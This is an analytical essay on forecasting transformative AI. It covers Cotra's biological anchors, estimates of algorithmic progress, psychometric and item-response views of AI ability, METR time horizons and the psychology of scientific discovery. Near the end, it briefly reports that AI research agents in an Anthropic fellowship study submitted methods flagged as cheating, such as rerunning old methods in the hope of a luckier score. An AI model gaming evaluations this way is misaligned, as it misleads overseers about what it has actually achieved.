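In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast. By then most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander used a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare the growth rates Cotra had expected with later measurements. Crox had graded a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI on AI research.

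| Yearly growth | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 11.7 |

(The 2.8 is the value that the other two figures in its column imply.)

Alexander thinks Cotra's model required effective compute to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. At the growth rate Cotra expected, that would happen around 2042, and at the rate estimated later, around 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would shorten the time from about 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in compute would shorten it to 18. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer.

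Algorithmic progress was the input she had examined least. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and relied mainly on one study. In that study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous. The best 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

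Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error on algorithmic progress, and the study's low rate accounts for the rest. Alexander suggests the rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Progress is faster on harder tasks that still have plenty of room for improvement.

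Even critics who wanted a higher number proposed figures that were far too low. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* suggested a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, or 1.5× to 1.7× a year, which is about half the later estimate.

### Nobody has settled the rate

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates close to 3.0×. Epoch AI estimated that the compute requirement halves every eight months (2.8× a year), another research group found about 3×, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×. But Epoch AI's other estimates, 6× and 10×, are much higher.

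The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from measuring how much less compute later developers need to match an existing level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a yearly rate of 16× or 60×, depending on how one averages across capability levels. Its author expects about 20× over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. These rates probably overstate progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can copy methods.

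The disagreement affects both the speed of the forecast and which anchors AI has already passed. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data center planned for 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Multiplying this by the gain from six years of algorithmic progress gives the equivalent amount with 2020 methods.

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Equivalent compute in 2026 | Highest anchor whose median it exceeds |
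|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Human lifetime |
| 3× | 3 × 10^30 | Human lifetime |
| 6× | 2 × 10^32 | Short horizon |
| 10× | 4 × 10^33 | Genome |
| 20× | 3 × 10^35 | Medium horizon |

If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, developers have yet to reach almost all of Cotra's anchors, so those predictions remain untested. If it is 20×, they have already reached the level at which she thought transformative AI was more likely than not, and the anchors were too low unless such a model appears soon. A forecaster who assumes faster algorithmic progress should therefore also raise their estimate of the compute required, which cancels part of the speedup. Alexander's comparison changes the rate but not the compute estimate.

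### Two objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from how much the other consumes. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to trust a prediction based on how many operations each performs.

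The analogy works for energy, but computing is more closely tied to performance. Larger training runs have improved models in a regular way, whereas raising wattage alone has never made a program more capable. Cotra also allowed for differences in efficiency, using a comparison of human technologies with natural ones in which the human ones typically consumed 10 to 1,000 times more energy. That comparison can't show what the factor is for minds, however, and her anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to support much of Yudkowsky's point.

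Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, argued in a post responding to skeptics that the method is "about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines". On this view, the anchors help rule out extreme positions. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has to explain why it would take more compute than all of evolution did, or why compute will stop growing. The argument is better at ruling out late dates than early ones, because a new method could need much less compute than any anchor except perhaps the lowest.

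Yudkowsky expected such a method, or at least thought it likely enough that a forecast of 2050 was too late. He argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. Alexander gives him credit for expecting earlier dates, but notes that those dates now look likely because deep learning itself advanced quickly. Reasoning models are the closest to the change Yudkowsky predicted, and a forecast based only on training compute leaves out part of the improvement they bring.

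The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, which has aged better. He argued that Cotra's long report mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since enough growth in computing will eventually reach even the evolution anchor. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the compute will arrive. Moore's law did not turn out to be the weak point, but nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs and based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single paper.

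The arithmetic supports him. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median. Most of the report is about the size of the gap, but its largest error was in the growth rate. Hobbhahn had warned that Cotra entered the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress as single values. If she had given them ranges as wide as those for the anchors, the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

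Cotra's horizon describes the experience that each training example requires, while METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do. A model can learn from short examples and then do long tasks, as Cotra suggested, so long time horizons in 2026 are compatible with short horizons in training. Alexander is therefore wrong to rule out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, without being transformative.

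One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, valued the report mainly as a framework that others could adjust, much as climate scientists use climate models. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can replace the compute trend with a data trend. Later forecasters built on the report. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces a line of models from Moravec through Cotra and Davidson, in which "effective compute" remained the common unit.

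### Brains as a source of designs

Neuroscientists can also influence the growth rate by giving AI researchers ideas. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, argued for this with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). One of their examples is DeepMind's Atari-playing system, which stored its past experiences and trained on them again, much as the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experiences during rest. Another is a method that protects the connections a network needs for old tasks while it learns new ones. It is modeled on the way some synapses become harder to change.

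Hassabis and his colleagues also thought neuroscience could help researchers choose between ideas. If an algorithm that engineers already use is also found in the brain, it is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and worth further work even if its first results are poor. They did not ask engineers to copy biology closely.

Brain research is therefore an input to algorithmic progress, but forecasters shouldn't add it to the growth rate as a separate term. Measurements of algorithmic progress count every saving in compute, whatever its source, so the 3× or 10× already includes any contribution from neuroscience. Neuroscience would belong in a more detailed model that explains what produces the savings. Even there, its recent share is probably small, because the large gains since 2017 have come from the transformer, greater scale and better data, none of which depended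 on new findings about the brain.

*A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behavior is innate rather than learned. A foal walks within hours of birth and a spider can hunt without lessons because evolution has encoded the necessary wiring in their genomes. This argument challenges the assumption, often made by engineers, that animals learn quickly because they have a superior learning algorithm.

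The genome is far too small to list every connection, though. It holds 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, which is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses even at the low estimate of 10^14 synapses. It must therefore contain compact rules for building circuits, and Zador suggested that this "genomic bottleneck" favors wiring that works in many situations.

If he is right, comparing a language model's training data with what a child hears is misleading, because training has to do the work of evolution as well as that of childhood. An estimate of 10^24 FLOP therefore leaves out most of the computation needed. But developers need to do the larger part only once, since a trained model can supply the starting point for many others, much as a genome does, and adapting it to a new task takes far less data than training from scratch. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create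 AGI* proposes a different division, in which the genome corresponds to the program that human engineers write and a lifetime corresponds to the whole training run. Data needs would then depend on how good a learning program people can design, and they might not have to repeat evolution's search at all.

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that if the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning, the scaling laws of today's networks are little help in predicting how much data a machine using that algorithm would need. A discovery in neuroscience could then make the lifetime anchor realistic after all.

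Cotra's figures give a rough estimate of how much time a smaller breakthrough would save. Suppose that human-level AI needs long-horizon training, and that neuroscientists discover how a genome-sized set of rules can specify a capable brain. The compute requirement would fall from 10^38 FLOP to 3 × 10^33, a factor of about 30,000. At a growth rate of 10.7× a year, that would save a little over four years. A forecaster who gives such a discovery a 5 percent chance in the next decade should include that chance of a sudden jump and leave the yearly growth rate unchanged.

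## How psychology measures ability, and whether AI has one ability or many

Cotra's anchors place human-level AI at a single point on one scale. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether even people's abilities fit on one scale. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem unrelated. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, developed largely around this finding. Its main tool is factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single general factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

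John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that the same correlations could arise without any common cause. In their "mutualism" model, abilities start out separate but help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then teaches the child more words.

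A forecaster who applies Carroll's hierarchy to AI needs one curve for general ability, plus a lead or lag for each kind of task. Under mutualism, the forecaster needs a curve for every ability and an estimate of the links between them. Suppose two abilities start at zero, and each gains 1 point a year plus 0.2 points for every point the other already has. After five years, both reach 7.4. If developers neglect one so that it stays at zero, the other reaches 5.

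Correlations alone can't show which model is right, because both predict them. The better test is to improve one ability and see whether the others also improve, which is much easier with a language model than with a child.

### From ability to a test score

Item response theory, the standard way to turn test answers into a measure of ability, gives the probability that a test-taker solves a task as

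**P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent.

Suppose AI ability rises by 1 point a year, and every task in a benchmark has the same difficulty and a = 1.5. The expected scores on two such benchmarks are as follows.

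| Year | Ability | Easier benchmark (b = 4) | Harder benchmark (b = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 3 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 5 | 82% | 5% |
| 5 | 6 | 95% | 18% |
| 6 | 7 | 99% | 50% |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but someone who watched only the easier benchmark would report a sudden breakthrough in years 2 to 4 and then a plateau. The harder benchmark would show almost no progress for three years.

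Converting each score into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), fixes this, because the log-odds rise by the same amount every year in this example. A rise from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71 to the log-odds, while one from 40 to 50 percent adds 0.41. Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low partly for this reason.

Real benchmarks follow the S-shape only loosely. Krakauer fitted three kinds of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks. An S-shaped curve fitted best on three benchmarks and a straight line on the other two. Each fit used only 7 to 10 points, and one of the S-curves leveled off at an impossible 104 percent. Such curves estimate a ceiling poorly until scores get close to it.

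### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this logistic idea to combine many benchmarks into one index. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using whatever scores exist. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them.

The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit, just as a thermometer has no scale until someone marks freezing and boiling on it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out about 14 months apart.

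*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method, reports that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation used neither dates nor compute. The table above shows how estimated capability can rise steadily while scores on individual benchmarks jump and then flatten.

### METR's time horizon

METR applies the formula to software tasks, but takes the difficulty of a task from the time a skilled person needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's model as

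**log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log2(task length)**

where α reflects the AI system's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which P is 50 percent. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A system with a four-hour horizon then has even odds on four-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80 percent reliability is one hour.

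If α rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential curve on METR's chart, so people who disagree about whether AI is improving "exponentially" may only be using different units.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the old trend, the horizon would have been about six hours by then. Over the next year, doubling every 3.6 months would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 270, while doubling every seven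 months would take it to about 90.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long a system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

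The scale has been least certain for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 collection had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). A strong model also solves most of the tasks in such a collection, and its successes on easy tasks are little evidence of how strong it is. In item response theory, a task that a model solves 98 percent of the time provides about one-thirteenth as much information as one it solves half the time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that collection, so it needed harder tasks.

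The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts any forecast date by about four months. The slope could be wrong, though, if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks are.

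Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness when they reanalyzed 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether one model was a bigger leap than another. Lewis is right about the size of leaps, but forecasters can often avoid the problem by predicting a concrete result, such as when AI will be able to do a given week-long task.

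Other kinds of work may need their own curves. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different levels, and expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but both double every 3.6 months, the field is about two years behind. Similar growth at different levels would fit Carroll's hierarchy well.

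The evidence from less tidy work fits it less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed in its November tests useful. Naam's figures imply that, at 80 percent reliability, the horizon was only about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own research work and 9 minutes on Google's. He compares these with 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from benchmarks. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's measured 27 hours is for 50 percent reliability. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the horizon at 80 percent would be about 7 hours. That is still 34 times OpenAI's figure, and if AI also improves more slowly at work inside the companies, as Naam finds, the lag will keep growing.

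### Factor analyses of language models

Since 2023 researchers have also run factor analyses in which each language model is a test-taker. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, used a few components, which are similar to factors, to predict how stronger models would perform. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, as did Krakauer.

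| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | Standard benchmarks | First component about 80%, first three about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
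| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

These percentages are higher than in people, but that doesn't show that AI has a more general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their tests were too similar, and declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

A more serious problem is that the models differ enormously in size and age. Suppose that within each generation of models, two abilities are uncorrelated and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If every new generation improves both, and generation averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation across all models is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9. Height and vocabulary similarly correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping text and that developers work to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks.

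One way around this is to compare models of about the same age. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop is weak evidence that one ability was splitting into several, because the later group contains only four models. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would put roughly 60 percent of the variance on the first component by chance.

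Developers have in effect run the better test by using reinforcement learning to improve models on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. That favors separate but linked curves over a single curve, at least for progress since 2024. One curve was a decent approximation for earlier years, when most gains came from larger training runs.

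### Human abilities as a scorecard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scorecard is based on a later model derived from Carroll's hierarchy and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

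The two models came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores reaches 100 percent in early 2029. But both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, while mathematics rose from 4 points to the maximum of 10, so it cannot add more. The total can therefore reach 100 only if developers make progress on the abilities that improved least between the two models, and the average past rate is weak evidence of how fast that will happen.

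Psychologists chose their tests because a person's performance on a few short tasks predicts a good deal about their performance on many others. An adult who can solve logic puzzles, for example, can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that this inference fails for AI, using a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

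Researchers compared people and 18 models on different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent) and best on vision (84 percent), while models did best on mathematics and procedures (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do worse where people did better. This is a modern case of Moravec's paradox, although the researchers exaggerated it by keeping only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

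A general factor among models is compatible with this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led or tied for the lead in all four broad categories, so a model that beats its rivals on one kind of task often beats them on others. But tasks don't become easy for AI in the same order as they do for people. A forecaster can use a general index to rank models, but needs separate evidence about when AI will reach human level on a given task.

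The four abilities also respond differently to the same change. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how long Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its reliability fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. If developers keep getting much of their progress from longer reasoning, vision will improve more slowly than mathematics unless they also find another way to improve it. About 73 percent of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

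The benchmark also measures consistency. Its questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries and passed 92.4 percent of families, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2 percent and passed 63 percent. If errors were independent, the two models would have passed only 70 and 23 percent of families, so much of the failure comes from particular questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial puzzle while mostly solving the other three.

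The comparison includes less evidence about people than about AI. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models. Each person tried a question only once, so nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row. The results are strong evidence that AI is uneven, but weaker evidence that it is less reliable than people.

### A developmental list of what was missing

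Developmental psychologists study which abilities children have early and how they build on them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake and three colleagues, uses this research to list abilities that deep learning lacked at the time. Infants expect objects to persist and people to have goals. Children learn the causes of things, combine familiar parts into new ideas, and use what they already know to learn faster. The paper leaves open whether engineers should build these abilities in or let networks learn them.

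Their main example was DeepMind's Atari-playing system, which had practiced each game for about 924 hours, while the human player had practiced for two. It still did badly at *Frostbite*, a game that rewards planning toward distant goals. By 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each, though it remained far below people at *Frostbite*.

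The list has a mixed record as a guide to what would be hard. GPT-3 was already learning new tasks from its prompt in 2020. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the nine best models passed 74 to 89 percent of the families that cover physical common sense, cause and effect, and implied meaning. Their weakest results were in vision, where two models passed fewer than 67 percent. Yet Lake and colleagues had counted object recognition among deep learning's successes.

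The part about learning from little experience has held up best. A model can use new examples while they are in its prompt, but GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means it did not keep what it learned. A forecaster in 2017 who expected every item on the list to hold AI back equally would have been too pessimistic about conversation and common sense, but roughly right about learning on the job.

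## The psychology of discovery: research as search, practice and many attempts

The simple model calculates algorithmic progress from research input without describing what researchers do to produce it. Psychologists have studied that work since the 1950s by watching people solve puzzles, timing them as they practice and counting what scientists publish. Three of their findings can each fill in part of the model.

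### Discovery as search

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI and cognitive psychology, treated a problem as a space of possible situations connected by permitted moves. Solving it means finding a path from the start to the goal. If there are ten possible moves at every step, there are 10 billion paths ten steps long, too many to try. People manage by using heuristics, rules of thumb that point to promising moves. A heuristic that cuts the ten moves at each step to three leaves about 59,000 paths.

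Simon thought scientists work the same way. He, Pat Langley and two other colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON, which they described in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). One program takes each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the length of its year (P), and searches for a combination of the two that is the same for every planet. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. D and P rise together, so it tries D/P. That falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

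The comparison with Kepler overstates what the program achieved, because its designers had already chosen the two quantities that matter. Simon could reply that choosing what to measure is also a search, through a larger space. But nobody knows how large that space is. The theory therefore explains why good judgment is valuable but doesn't help predict when a breakthrough will come.

David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar (1988) added that scientists search two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. They gave adults a programmable toy vehicle and asked them to work out what its "repeat" key did. Most people first guessed that entering a number N made the vehicle run the whole program N times, but it repeated only the last N steps. A good hypothesis can replace many experiments, since participants who thought of the right rule and then tested it needed about half as many as those who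 ran trials until the results suggested it.

### Practice

In 1981 Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a law for how people speed up at a task:

**T = B × N^−α**

T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first, and α sets how fast people improve. With α = 0.4, ten times the practice cuts the time to about 40 percent of what it was. A task that takes 100 minutes at first takes about 40 on the tenth attempt, 16 on the hundredth and 6 on the thousandth.

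In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) explained why improvement slows with practice by proposing that people store familiar patterns as single units, or chunks. Small patterns come up constantly and large ones rarely, so the larger chunks learned later save time less often. They built a program that learned this way, and it also got faster with practice.

Under this law, the speed of progress depends on how quickly practice accumulates. If researchers run the same number of experiments every year, improvement soon becomes hard to see. If the total number of experiments grows 2.5× a year, the rate at which quarterly sales of AI computing power grow, the time per task falls by 31 percent every year, which is exponential progress. The scaling law that Gwern relied on has the same form with a much smaller exponent, and models kept improving because developers kept multiplying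 the compute.

Later work has cast doubt on whether the power law of practice is exact. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues (2000) showed that averaging many people's learning curves can produce a power law that no individual follows. An exponential curve, which flattens out sooner, fits individuals better. People also improve suddenly when they find a better strategy. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) tracked a simple assembly task over a long period and found slumps and breakthroughs that departed from the curve. One slump came from a mismatch between the worker's skill and the surroundings that practice alone would not have fixed.

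The law also describes one task repeated many times, so it suits the routine parts of research, such as setting up experiments and fixing code. It does not predict well how often researchers will have new ideas.

### Attempts

Dean Simonton, a psychologist who studied the careers of eminent scientists and artists, proposed that a person's successes are roughly proportional to the number of works they produce. Under this "equal-odds rule", a scientist's next paper has about the same chance of being major whether it comes early or late in a career. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) cites analyses of thousands of careers in which a person's biggest hit fell at a random point.

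The odds are only approximately equal within a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that each of a person's top three works falls at a random point in their career, but that the three tend to fall close together. The odds also differ between people. One model treats a paper's citations as personal ability multiplied by luck. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, replies that this "ability" may be skill at marketing, since the correlation between popularity and quality ratings was only 0.022 for books and 0.15 for films. This objection matters less for AI methods, because a company can measure whether a new method saves compute.

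Practice also seems to raise the odds of success. Thomas Edison began to obtain patents after seven years, but *Probing the Mind Behind the (Literal and Figurative) Lightbulb* (2014), a critique of Simonton's work, points out that most of his successes came around the ten-year mark, which is how long people supposedly need to become experts.

A larger problem is that the rule rests on correlations. Prolific scientists may have more talent, money or assistants, so doubling someone's output might not double their successes. Scientists also choose which ideas to publish, so the rule is weak evidence about unfiltered ideas, which an AI system can produce by the thousand.

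Suppose an idea has a 1 percent chance of working, and retesting it always gives the same result. A group that used to run 100 experiments now runs 1,000.

| Experiments | Distinct ideas | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all different | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000, all different | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000, picked at random from 200 ideas | 199 | 2 | 86% |
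| 1,000, trying each of 100 ideas ten times | 100 | 1 | 63% |

Ten times the experiments can therefore yield anything from ten times the successes to no more than before.

The group must also recognize which of its ideas are good. Suppose 1 percent of them are, a quick first test passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad ones, and the group has time for 20 full-scale trials. With 100 ideas, about six pass and all of them get a trial, which finds 0.9 good ideas on average. With 1,000 ideas, about 58 pass, of which nine are good, and 20 trials find only about three of those. If better judgment cuts the share of bad ideas that pass to 0.5 percent, the group with 1,000 ideas can try all nine good ideas that pass, while the group with 100 still finds 0.9. Better judgment therefore helps most once ideas are plentiful, and until then it helps more to generate additional ideas.

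### AI researchers on problems with a score

AI has greatly reduced the time and labor an attempt takes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, set teams of five AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For seven of the ten behaviors, 28 experienced researchers also contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on them. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the people 20 percent.

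The AI could have won simply because it made more attempts. Its result was the best of roughly 150 methods per behavior, against about four human ideas. If all of these had been independent and equally good on average, the best would have come from the AI 97 percent of the time, and the AI would have won on all seven behaviors 82 percent of the time. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is poor evidence that an AI's typical idea is better than a person's, but good evidence that a company can now buy many attempts cheaply, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a person.

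The agents' attempts were far from independent. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, yet scores kept rising. Repeats are worthless in the worked example, but here the agents could use the score from each variation to choose the next. However, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, including 26 exact repeats that reran an old method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

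*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure judgment separately from programming skill and the amount of experimenting. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one chip per attempt. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried out every experiment. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

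This advantage in compute has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Forecasters would predict an explosion from the first trend but steady progress from the second, so they have to decide whether speed or quality limits AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 AI submissions they classified or in any of the experts' submissions, so the lack of invention may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

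### Judging surprises and proposals

In the 1990s Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories. More than half of the experimental results he recorded were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first, often sensibly, and began to question the theory when a surprise kept recurring. Colleagues helped because someone who hadn't run the experiment could more easily suggest another explanation. Groups whose members had varied backgrounds also had more analogies to draw on. Dunbar watched only a few successful laboratories, so his work describes how groups use surprises but doesn't show how much this speeds up their research.

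Models are still poor at telling a surprising result from noise. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on a gain that was due to chance.

Proposals are harder to judge than results because there is no score to go by. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. The best model picked the winner 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for researchers outside the discussion. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored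 near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to guarantee skill at judging proposals.

The human figure also needs care, because researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it is fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers who have talked. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

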